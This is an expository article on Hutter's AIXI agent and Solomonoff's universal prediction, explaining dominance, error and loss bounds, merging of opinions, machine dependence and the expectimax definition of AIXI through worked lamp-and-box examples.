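# AIXI and universal prediction: what dominance results show about optimal action

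## Predicting a sequence and acting in an environment

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, combining two older theories. The first is Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, in which a forecaster averages over every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. The second is sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when each one affects what comes after it.

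Nobody can run AIXI on a real computer, because the model places no limit on computation. Even so, unlimited computing power would not make every problem trivial. It would allow perfect chess by searching the whole game tree, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not become trivial in the same way. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that these problems still lack a precise statement, let alone an algorithm. An agent with unlimited computing power would also still have to find out what kind of world it is in.

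### A lamp and a forecaster

In the prediction problem, a source emits a sequence of symbols and a forecaster predicts how it will continue. For example, a lamp on a closed box might flash green or red once a second, with the forecaster giving a probability for green before each flash. The forecasts never reach the box, so they can't affect the colours. Each colour may, however, depend on all the colours before it. Many problems fit this description, since any data that a computer can store is a string of bits.

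Suppose the forecaster considers two hypotheses, that the lamp is always green and that each flash is a fair coin toss, and gives each probability 1/2 before the first flash. These starting weights are the prior. The first three flashes are green, which has probability 1 under "always green" and 1/8 under the coin toss, so Bayes' rule changes the weights to 8/9 and 1/9. These new weights are the posterior. To predict the fourth flash, the forecaster averages the two hypotheses' forecasts using the posterior weights, which gives green a probability of 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. A single red flash would permanently reduce the weight of "always green" to zero.

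The recipe works for any countable class of sources, that is, any class whose members fit on a numbered list, even an endless one. Let ν(x) be the probability that source ν begins with the string x, and let w(ν) be the prior weight of ν. Then

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)  and  w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x),

with the sum over the whole class. The average ξ is the Bayesian mixture, and w(ν | x) is the posterior weight of ν after the data x. Countability matters because an endless list still leaves room to give every member something: 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third. A weight of zero would be fatal. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis under Hutter's supervision, points out that no evidence whatsoever can revive a hypothesis that starts at zero. Positive weights also give ξ the property of dominance (every finite sequence gets at least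 a fixed fraction of the probability that the true source gives it), on which the guarantees about prediction rest. All of this presupposes that the true source is somewhere on the list, an assumption that goes by the name of realizability.

### Solomonoff's prior

A forecaster who doesn't know what kind of source produces a sequence needs a list of hypotheses long enough to include whatever the source might be, and a principled way to spread the prior over that list. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed deriving the prior from a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited memory tape. A universal one can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program. There are many universal machines, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language.

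Now feed the machine an endless run of fair coin tosses in place of a program. The chance that the tosses begin with one particular program p, of length |p| bits, is 2^(−|p|). Solomonoff's M(x) is the chance that the machine then prints something that starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs that make the machine print x, whatever they print afterwards (a program and its own extensions count once). Every extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose that "print green for ever" takes 10 bits and "print green fifty times, then red for ever" takes 18, because the longer program has to spell out the number fifty. After fifty greens neither program has made a mistake, and their weights still stand at 2^8 to 1, or 256 to 1, in favour of another green.

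Leike connects this with two old maxims. Short programs get more weight, which matches Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Every program that prints the data stays in the sum, which matches Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts.

M is not quite a probability distribution, a peculiarity that recurs throughout the theory. Some programs print "green, red" and then compute forever without printing another symbol. Such a program adds to the probability of "green, red" but to neither of its two continuations, so the probabilities of the continuations sum to less than the probability of "green, red". A probability assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure, and the missing probability represents sequences that stop. An ordinary probability measure is the special case with no shortfall.

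M also cannot be computed exactly, but a procedure can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a running total when it prints x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). But we cannot tell how close it is, because a program that has not yet printed x may still do so. A function that some procedure can approximate from below in this way, even with no bound on the remaining error, is called lower semicomputable.

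Lower semicomputable semimeasures are useful here because they can be listed. Each one corresponds to a Turing machine that writes its output symbol by symbol and never goes back to change it, so a list of such machines is a list of the semimeasures. The class is therefore countable, and one can take a Bayesian mixture over all of it. Leike cites a 2011 proof by Wood and colleagues that M is such a mixture, with prior weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that picks ν out of the list. M can therefore be obtained either by feeding coin tosses into a computer or by averaging over all the semimeasures with more weight on simple ones.

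The 1964 paper contained few rigorous results, according to its abstract. A 1978 paper proved that the forecasts of M converge to the true probabilities for any computable source.

### The same box with two buttons

The box now has two buttons, left and right, and a slot that pays out between 0 and 1 after every press. An agent presses a button, sees the lamp, collects the payment and presses again. Each press is an action. After each action, the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation (the colour of the lamp) and a reward (the payment). The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, for instance "left, red, 0.5; right, green, 0". A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history, possibly with some randomness. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Later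 actions cannot change earlier percepts. The policy and environment together determine the probability of every history.

Suppose this box needs warming up. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives a reward of 0 on its first press and 1 on every press after that. The lamp shows red until the first press of the right button and green from that press on. This is the true environment, the one the agent actually faces, written μ in the literature.

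Which policy is best? Adding up the payments does not settle it, because pressing left for ever and pressing right for ever both bring in an infinite amount. The usual remedy is discounting. The reward at step k counts with a weight γₖ, and the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy π in μ, after a history h that has led up to step t, is then

V(π, μ, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h ],

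where E is the expectation when π acts in μ, rₖ is the reward at step k, and Γₜ is the sum of all the weights from step t onwards. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

Geometric discounting, the most common kind, sets γₖ to the k-th power of a constant γ below 1. Always pressing left then has value 0.5. Always pressing right earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so its value from the start is exactly γ. Pressing right is therefore better at γ = 0.9 but worse at γ = 0.4, where the agent gives later rewards too little weight to make up for missing the first one.

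An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value after every history, including histories it would never produce. For example, at γ = 0.4 the optimal policy presses left on a cold box and right on a warm one, although an agent that follows it from the start will never see a warm box. Leike assumes bounded rewards, finitely many actions and percepts, and discount weights with a finite sum. Under these assumptions, every environment has an optimal policy.

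How far ahead such an agent looks depends on the weights. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the remaining weight, say 99 per cent. It is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 6 steps at γ = 0.4, regardless of the agent's age. If the reward at step k instead has weight 1/k², the effective horizon at step t is about 99t steps, so the agent plans further ahead as it ages. In both cases the weight attached to a given step never changes, so the agent does not revise its plans merely because time has passed.

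Reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents that learn from reward by trial and error, mostly works with a tamer kind of environment, the Markov decision process, in which the last observation and the current action are enough to predict the next percept. The theory of AIXI drops that restriction. Its environments may depend on the entire history, and they may contain traps, parts with low reward that no later action can leave. (A box that jams for good after one wrong press would be an example.)

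So far the agent has known how the box works, so finding the best policy only requires planning. Hutter says in the 2003 article that this part of the theory is unremarkable. The difficulty begins when μ is unknown. Suppose the agent also considers it possible that the right button is dead. In that environment the left button still gives a reward of 0.5, but the right one gives nothing and the lamp always stays red. Give each environment a prior weight of one half. Pressing left produces a red lamp and a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the posterior stays at one half each even after a thousand presses. A single press of the right button reveals which environment the agent is in, because the lamp turns green if the button works and otherwise stays red.

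The forecaster watching the lamp didn't have this problem, because even a bad forecast didn't stop it from seeing the next flash. An agent sees only the results of the buttons it presses, and to try the right button it must give up a guaranteed reward of 0.5 at that step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

The mixture ξ carries over, except that it now takes the agent's actions as inputs and assigns them no probability. Each environment in the class gives probabilities for percepts once the actions are fixed, and ξ averages those probabilities using the prior weights, as before. Solomonoff's prior can be extended by letting each program read the agent's actions and print percepts in reply. If the prior gives positive weight to every lower semicomputable environment, it is a universal prior and ξ is the universal mixture. AIXI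 is, roughly, the agent that picks the policy with the highest value in ξ, as though ξ were the true environment.

### From Solomonoff to AIXI

Solomonoff first presented his results at a conference at Caltech in 1960, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, and published them in two parts in 1964. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin soon developed closely related ideas, and the three men's work became algorithmic information theory. For decades the subject had little to do with decision theory. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the two foundations of AIXI "otherwise unconnected".

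Hutter connected prediction and action in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which separated passive problems from active ones. When a system's output has no influence on the environment, as in sequence prediction or classification, the problem is induction and Solomonoff's theory applies directly. Playing a game does not reduce to induction, nor does searching for the minimum of an unknown function, where the points tried determine what the searcher learns. For the active problems, Hutter proposed replacing the unknown μ with ξ.

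Hutter's technical report *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) offered "strong arguments" that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) set out the full theory. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, with the quotation marks in the original. The latest textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior", a status that Leike had set out to dispel in his thesis eight years earlier.

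Even in Hutter's early writing, the case for the predictor was stronger than the case for the agent. In the 2003 article he thought it fair to say that sequence prediction has a universally optimal solution, and he had theorems to support this, but he wrote only that "we claim" AIXI to be universally optimal. In the first report he acknowledged difficulties in proving rigorously in what sense AIXI is optimal. He also showed there that AIXI, contrary to what one would expect, does not reduce to Solomonoff's predictor when its only task is to predict a sequence. One reason Hutter gives is that ξ assigns probabilities only to what the agent receives, not to its actions. All he could prove for AIXI on that task was a weak error bound in a very limited setting.

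The theory uses the same mixture ξ for prediction and for action. As a predictor, ξ has strong guarantees for every source in the class. Is an agent that uses ξ to choose its actions also near-optimal in every environment in the class?

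## Dominance and what it guarantees about prediction

Every guarantee for the predictor starts from one inequality. If μ is the true source and w(μ) its prior weight, then for every finite sequence x

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x).

The mixture ξ(x) is the sum of w(ν)ν(x) over the whole class. No term is negative and w(μ)μ(x) is one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x). This inequality, called dominance, holds for every member of the class with that member's own weight, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which member is μ.

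The inequality restricts ξ severely over long sequences, because the fraction w(μ) stays the same however long the sequence is. With w(μ) = 2^(−20), about one in a million, ξ may give the observed sequence as little as a millionth of the probability that μ gives it, but no less, whether the lamp has flashed ten times or ten billion. Suppose the lamp behaves like a fair coin and a forecaster gives green a probability of 0.6 every time. On a sequence with as many reds as greens, the probability the forecaster gives the whole sequence shrinks by about 2 per cent per flash relative to the coin's, and after some 680 flashes it is less than a millionth of the coin's. A mixture that contains the coin with weight 2^(−20) therefore cannot keep making this mistake.

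### From the inequality to a total loss

Charge a forecaster −ln p whenever an outcome occurs to which the forecast gave probability p. This is the log loss. It is 0 for a correct forecast made with certainty, 0.69 for even odds, and 4.6 if the forecast gave the outcome 1 per cent. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so the losses add up to −ln ξ(x). Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

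−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w(μ)).

The mixture's total loss is thus at most ln(1/w(μ)) above that of a forecaster who knows μ. If w(μ) = 2^(−20), the difference is at most 20 ln 2, which is about 13.9 nats, or 20 bits. This bound holds on every sequence, so it also holds on average over the sequences that μ produces. The expected excess loss over the first n steps is the relative entropy Dₙ, so Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) for every n.

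No forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities, so the expected excess loss at each step is never negative. The sum of these excess losses over infinitely many steps is at most 13.9, so they must converge to zero.

A small excess loss also means accurate probabilities. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, uses the fact that the expected excess at each step is at least the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts, with one square for each possible symbol. Hence

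Σₜ E[ Σₐ (μ(a | x₍<t₎) − ξ(a | x₍<t₎))² ] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)),

where x₍<t₎ is the sequence before step t and a runs over the symbols. With a two-colour lamp, an error of 0.1 in the probability of green comes with an equal error for red, and the two squares add 0.02 to the sum. At a weight of 2^(−20), the expected number of flashes on which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most 13.86/0.02 = 693, however long the lamp keeps flashing.

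A bound on expected error still allows a small chance of very large error. Hutter and Muchnik's *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2007) bounds that chance using the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The expected sum of the distances over all steps is at most ln(1/w(μ)), and the probability that the sum exceeds this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). If w(μ) is 2^(−20), the probability that the sum reaches 24 is below 1 per cent.

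### Counting wrong guesses

Now let the forecaster name a colour before each flash, always the one that is more probable under ξ, and count the errors.

When the source is deterministic, μ gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, the colour that appears had probability at most 1/2, because the colour named had at least as much. Each error therefore at least halves ξ(x), and a correct guess never raises it. Since ξ(x) starts at 1 and, by dominance, never falls below w(μ), the forecaster makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) errors in total. For a weight of 2^(−20), that is at most 20 errors.

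For Solomonoff's M, program length replaces the weight in the error bound, so if a 10-bit program prints the sequence, M makes at most ten errors on it. The shortest program for the sequence gives the best bound of this kind, though Leike points out that no algorithm can find that bound in general, since Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. The bound also doesn't specify when the errors occur. If the lamp flashes green fifty times and then red for ever, the forecaster will almost certainly be wrong at flash 51, because the first fifty flashes gave it good reason to expect green.

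In general, no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 20 errors. Suppose the class contains 2^20 sequences, one for each way of colouring the first 20 flashes, each with weight 2^(−20). Whatever deterministic rule the forecaster follows, one of these sequences contradicts it on all 20 flashes. Hutter uses this argument to show that the bound is sharp.

If the source is noisy, even the informed forecaster makes errors, so the fair measure is how many more the mixture makes. Let E be the expected number of errors of the informed forecaster up to some step, and let S be the sum of squared differences up to that step, which is at most ln(1/w(μ)). Hutter proves that

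extra errors ≤ S + √(4ES + S²).

With w(μ) = 2^(−20) and E = 1,000, S is at most 13.86 and the right-hand side is 13.86 + √(55,452 + 192), or about 250. The mixture therefore makes at most 1,250 errors in expectation when the informed forecaster makes 1,000. If the informed forecaster makes a million errors, the bound on the mixture's extra errors is about 7,460, or less than 1 per cent. The ratio of the two error counts tends to 1, though the difference may keep growing.

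The square root comes from sources that stay close to fifty-fifty. Suppose μ gives one colour a probability of 0.5 + δ at every flash, while ξ stays at 0.5 and the forecaster keeps naming the other colour. Each flash then adds 2δ extra expected errors but only 2δ² to the squared differences. If the squared differences over n flashes sum to S, then δ can be as large as √(S/2n), and the extra errors come to 2δn = √(2nS). The informed forecaster is wrong on nearly half the flashes, so n is about 2E, and √(2nS) is about √(4ES). For any deterministic prediction method, Hutter constructs a class and a source on which the method makes at least half the extra errors the bound allows, so no general improvement can exceed a factor of two.

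If the true probabilities of a two-symbol source always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the bound no longer needs the square root. Leike proves that the expected number of extra errors is then at most Dₙ/ε. For a lamp that flashes green 60 per cent of the time, ε is 0.1, and with a weight of 2^(−20) the expected number of extra errors is at most 139 over the infinite future.

Similar bounds apply to decisions that depend on a forecast. In Hutter's example, carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while wearing sunglasses gives a loss of 0 if it is sunny and 1 if it rains. The umbrella is the better choice when the probability of rain is above 1/8. For any losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss of someone who chooses by ξ exceeds that of someone who chooses by μ by at most D + √(4LD + D²), where D is the relative entropy and L is the expected loss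 of the person using μ.

He also applies the result to gambling. A dealer has two dice, one with two black faces and four white, the other with four black and two white, and picks one for each throw by a fixed rule, such as the digits of π. A bet costs $3, and correctly guessing the colour returns $5. Someone who knows the rule makes an average profit of a third of a dollar per round. Someone who bets using ξ has a positive expected profit after at most 330 · ln(1/w(μ)) rounds, which is about 4,600 if the prior weight w(μ) is 2^(−20).

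All these proofs assume that the predictor's choice does not affect what comes next. Under the same assumption, Hutter shows that the mixture is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well on every source in the class and better on at least one.

### Changing the universal machine

Every bound so far contains the weight w(μ). In the universal mixture this weight is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ and depends on the machine that runs the program.

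Take two universal machines, U and V. Because U is universal, some program makes it imitate V. Put that program, c bits long, in front of any program for V, and U will produce the same output as V. So for every object x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

This is the invariance theorem. The number c depends on the two machines but not on x, just as a single interpreter written in one programming language can run every program in another. Exchanging U and V gives a second inequality with its own constant. Moving from V to U therefore raises ln(1/w(μ)) by at most c ln 2, and the error bound for a deterministic sequence by at most c. The bound stays finite, and convergence holds with either machine.

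But the constant may be far larger than the program length it is added to. Suppose a source has a 20-bit program on V and the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, which is modest for an interpreter. For a deterministic sequence, the bound on errors rises from 20 on V to 1,020 on U. For the noisy source on which the informed forecaster makes 1,000 errors, the bound on extra errors rises from 250 to about 2,530.

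There is no largest constant either. A contrived machine could have a one-bit program for "green a million times, then red for ever". If a forecaster used this machine on a lamp that is always green, it would confidently predict red after a million greens. The next flash would refute that program, so the harm is limited, but the machine's designer could have placed the mistake at any flash. Leike notes that, because of the size of the constant, no finite-time guarantee can be independent of the machine.

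One remedy would be to identify a class of natural universal machines, but nobody has done so. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* ranks this as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

### Merging of opinions

The choice of machine matters much less in the long run. The strongest long-run result is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, before Solomonoff's theory appeared in its published form. The error bounds concern the next flash, while this theorem covers all questions about the entire future at once, including whether the lamp will ever flash red again.

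An event is any set of infinite sequences that has a probability. The theorem assumes absolute continuity, meaning that every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. Under this condition, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between ξ(A | x₍<t₎) and μ(A | x₍<t₎) over all events A shrinks to zero as t grows. This includes events that no finite amount of data could settle.

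Dominance holds for any event A, not only for finite sequences. The mixture probability ξ(A) is the weighted sum of the ν(A), so ξ(A) ≥ w(μ)μ(A). Since w(μ) is positive, μ(A) must be zero whenever ξ(A) is zero, which means that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ.

The intuition for merging comes from how the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) changes as the sequence grows. When μ produces the data, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next symbol equals its present value. A nonnegative martingale converges to a finite limit with probability 1, and dominance keeps that limit at or above w(μ). Once the ratio has settled near a positive number, ξ and μ must give nearly equal probabilities to any further stretch of the sequence that actually occurs, since a lasting disagreement would move the ratio again. Leike organises his account of learning around this ratio, with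 the quality of the guarantee depending on whether, and how fast, the ratio approaches zero.

The forecaster whose two hypotheses were "always green" and the fair coin illustrates merging. After n greens, ξ gives a probability of 2^n/(2^n + 1) that red never appears, which is 1,024/1,025 after ten greens.

A forecaster can predict the next flash accurately without merging with the true source. Laplace's rule forecasts each colour roughly by its frequency so far. If a lamp flashes green 60 per cent of the time at random, the rule's forecasts for green converge to 0.6. Yet at every stage the rule gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of green is exactly 0.6, which is certain under the true source. No forecaster can merge in the full sense with every biased coin, because there are uncountably many possible biases. Counting errors is an even weaker test. Leike gives the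 example of a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/3 and a forecaster who always puts that probability at 1/4. Both the forecaster and someone who knows the coin always guess 0, so the forecaster makes no extra errors but never learns the right probability.

Blackwell and Dubins's condition is weaker than dominance. Suppose a lamp flashes green with probability 2/3 until its first red, and with probability 1/2 after that. A forecaster who assumes a fair coin throughout does not dominate this source, because the probability they assign to a run of t greens is (3/4)^t times the true one. But with probability 1 a red eventually appears, and from then on the forecaster's probabilities match the true ones exactly. The predictions therefore merge, although the excess loss has no fixed limit because it depends on how long the first run of greens lasts. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so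 it cannot replace the bounds that contain w(μ).

Leike regards merging as the essential property for an agent that has to act, because choosing actions well requires accurate beliefs about their consequences.

### Success if the source is in the class, or success relative to rivals

We can understand what dominance achieves in two ways, which rest on different assumptions. Sterkenburg (2026) calls them reliability and optimality in *Solomonoff induction*.

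In reliability results, the members of the class are hypotheses about the source of the data. If one of them is the true source μ, then with probability 1 the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The squared-error bound, the error counts and merging are all reliability results, since each refers to μ. For the universal class, the assumption is that some computable process, possibly a random one, generates the data. This is far weaker than statisticians' usual assumptions, but it is still an assumption about nature. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature does not share the computational limits of statisticians.

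The optimality result compares the mixture with the members of its class, treated as rival forecasters, and assumes nothing about where the data come from. Rival i starts with weight w(i), and Bayes' rule updates the weights after each flash as before, but a weight is now a measure of past performance rather than of belief in a hypothesis. By the dominance inequality, the mixture's total log loss on any finite sequence exceeds that of rival i by at most −log w(i). This bound involves neither μ nor an expectation. If a rival starts with weight 2^(−20), the mixture's loss is at most 20 bits greater than the rival's after a million flashes, even if an adversary chooses the colours.

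Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, and tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. His version was not convincing. The mixture comes closer if success means a low total log loss and the rivals are all the computable forecasters.

The guarantee does not extend to every notion of success. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's forecasts are not guaranteed to converge on a sequence whenever some rival's do. The mixture can also keep making more wrong guesses than a rival. Suppose a lamp flashes green 55 times in every hundred and red the rest, well mixed, and the mixture gives equal initial weights to two rivals. Ann gives green a probability of 0.9 at every flash, and Bea always gives it 0.45. Ann therefore always guesses green and is wrong 45 times in a hundred,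 while Bea always guesses red and is wrong 55 times. But Ann's overconfidence gives her a large loss whenever red appears, so her log loss averages 1.09 nats per flash against Bea's 0.71. The weight moves to Bea, so the mixture also guesses red and continues to make ten more errors than Ann in every hundred flashes. Its total log loss stays within one bit of Bea's and far below Ann's, as the theorem requires.

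The error bound would have ruled out this outcome if either Ann or Bea had described the lamp correctly. The bound holds on average over sequences generated by a member of the class, but neither Ann's nor Bea's description generates the lamp's sequence. A separate field, prediction with expert advice, makes no assumption about the source. Hutter observes that its error bounds have the same structure as his, although the algorithms and proofs are quite different.

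### A sequence that defeats any given forecaster

No forecaster succeeds on every sequence. Suppose that whichever of the two colours the forecaster names, the lamp flashes the other. The forecaster is then wrong every time and incurs at least one bit of log loss per flash. Yet the sequence is deterministic, and someone who knew it in advance would make no errors.

If a forecaster's method is computable, a program can run it and generate a sequence by outputting the opposite of each prediction. So every computable forecaster fails on some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which aimed at a formal method for inductive inference. Sterkenburg states the result as a conflict between two requirements for a universal method, since no method can both be computable and eventually detect every computable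 pattern.

The universal mixture avoids this problem by giving up the second requirement. There is still a sequence on which it makes infinitely many wrong predictions, but no program can produce that sequence. By the halving argument, the mixture would make at most 20 wrong predictions on a sequence produced by a 20-bit program.

On a sequence that defeats the mixture, the mixture loses at least n bits over the first n flashes. Because the mixture is optimal, it is never more than 20 bits behind a rival with weight 2^(−20), so that rival must lose at least n − 20 bits. Fair-coin forecasts, which give each outcome probability 1/2, would lose exactly n bits. The same argument applies to every computable forecaster, with its own constant in place of 20, so none can beat fair-coin forecasts by more than its constant on this sequence.

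The remaining difficulty is that nobody can use the mixture. If the rivals are the forecasting methods that people could carry out, the mixture of all of them is not among them, so it is odd to recommend it as the best available method. Solomonoff's M, which averages over the lower semicomputable semimeasures, does belong to the class it averages. Sterkenburg reads this as an attempt to get around Putnam's argument and concludes that it fails, because a more general version of the argument also applies to M.

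*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines this difficulty with the choice of machine. Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can answer the complaint that the predictions depend on an arbitrary machine by appealing to long-run convergence, and the complaint that M is uncomputable by appealing to computable approximations. They cannot give both answers together, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as M. Putnam's construction shows that for any computable approximation there is a computable sequence on which the approximation is wrong for ever and M makes only finitely many errors.

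### Single flashes and single sequences

Even for a computable source, the guarantees limit the total error but not the error at a particular step. Suppose that the lamp has been green for n − 1 flashes. Up to a constant factor, M gives red a probability of 2^(−K(n)) at flash n, where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n, because "green until flash n, then red" is a short program whenever n is easy to describe. Most numbers around a million take about 20 bits or more to specify, but 1,048,576 takes far fewer because it is 2^20, so M gives red a noticeably higher probability at that flash than at its neighbours. Such increases recur forever at larger and larger simple numbers. As *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* explains, the probability of a wrong prediction goes to zero more slowly than any computable sequence of numbers with a finite sum, even though its own sum is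 finite.

The phrase "with probability 1" also allows exceptions. If the lamp behaves like a fair coin, a sequence that is green forever has probability zero, so it matters little if M fails to converge to one half on it. It would be more troubling if M failed on a sequence that looks entirely random, a notion Per Martin-Löf made precise in the 1960s. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test of having come from μ, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Equivalently, M(x) never exceeds some constant multiple of μ(x) on the initial pieces x of the sequence. These sequences have total probability 1. Several researchers tried to prove that M converges on every one of them, and at least two publications contained erroneous proofs.

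Hutter and Muchnik constructed a sequence that is random for the fair coin and a universal semimeasure whose forecasts on that sequence do not converge to one half. On a random sequence, dominance keeps the ratio M(x)/μ(x) above one positive constant and randomness keeps it below another, but the ratio need not converge. If one universal semimeasure's forecasts do converge on the constructed sequence, averaging it with a specially built semimeasure gives another universal semimeasure whose forecasts do not. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some universal semimeasure converges on every random sequence. According to Leike, later work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter shows that convergence fails in general.

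Hutter and Muchnik also found a mixture over a smaller class that does converge on all random sequences but does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. For a closely related mixture, the known bound on the total error grows doubly exponentially with the complexity of μ, whereas for M the bound on the expected total error grows only in proportion to that complexity. The sequences on which M fails to converge have total probability zero under μ, so they do not affect any bound on expected loss or expected errors.

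## How AIXI turns a mixture predictor into actions

AIXI consists of a mixture that takes actions as inputs and a rule for choosing among those actions.

### Environments that take actions as inputs

Write a₁…aₜ for the first t actions and e₁…eₜ for the first t percepts. Multiplying the probabilities that an environment ν gives to the successive percepts yields the probability of the whole run:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

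The double bar separates the percepts from the actions, and ν assigns probabilities only to the percepts. Leike warns against reading ν as a joint distribution over both. For example, an environment specifies the probability of a green lamp if the agent presses right, but not the probability that the agent presses right.

The mixture averages the environments as before:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

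For AIXI, the sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments, and w(ν) is usually 2^(−K(ν)). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also defines AIXI as the Bayesian agent in a universal mixture. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use the name slightly differently, to mean the optimal policy for a mixture over any countable class.

After a history h with actions a₁…aₜ and percepts e₁…eₜ, the posterior weight of ν is

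w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Only the percepts count as evidence about the environment. The probability that a policy π and an environment ν produce the history h is a factor for the actions times a factor for the percepts. The action factor depends only on π, so it is the same for every environment and cancels in Bayes' rule. AIXI's own choices add no evidence because they depend only on the history, which AIXI already has. By contrast, a bystander who watches an expert press only the left button learns something about the box, because the expert's choices depend on knowledge the bystander lacks.

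Hutter considered several other ways of bringing actions into ξ and ruled out all but one, which treats the actions as random variables too and then conditions on them. Under that definition, a hypothesis could gain weight by predicting the agent's own behaviour well. He left this alternative open and built AIXI with actions as inputs.

### Maximizing and averaging in turn

Suppose the agent plans up to a last step m and wants the largest expected total reward. It can find the best action by working backwards. At step m, it averages the reward of each action over the possible percepts, using the probabilities from ξ, and notes the best average. One step earlier, each action leads to several possible percepts, and each percept leads to a situation whose best average the agent has just worked out. So it adds that figure to the immediate reward, averages over the percepts and again notes the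 best action. In symbols,

V\*(ξ, h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · [ r(e) + V\*(ξ, hae) ],

where V\*(ξ, h) is the highest expected total reward from history h onwards, r(e) is the reward contained in the percept e, and V\* is zero once step m has passed. AIXI takes the action that attains the maximum. Computer scientists know this alternation of maximum and expectation as expectimax.

Writing out the recursion in full gives the mixture form of AIXI:

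aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ).

The argmax picks the action aₜ that makes the rest of the expression largest. The first Σ runs over the possible percepts eₜ, the next max over the actions aₜ₊₁, the next Σ over the percepts eₜ₊₁, and so on up to aₘ and eₘ. The bracket is the total reward in one imagined future, and the last factor is the probability of that future's percepts, given the history and the imagined actions. Because the maximum over aₜ₊₁ comes after the sum over eₜ, the agent can plan a different second action for each percept it might receive first.

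The program form replaces the probability in the last factor with a sum over programs:

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−|q|),

where the final sum runs over every program q that, when it reads the actions a₁…aₘ, prints the percepts e₁…eₘ in reply. Here |q| is the length of q in bits. The percepts e₁…eₘ include those the agent has already received, so a program that would have printed a different past drops out of the sum. This replaces the posterior update. The mixture form also divides by the probability of the past percepts, but that number is the same for every action and can't change which one is best.

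Each program q is deterministic, so it takes many programs to represent a box that pays at random. Each program has its own list of payments, and their combined weights reproduce the box's probabilities.

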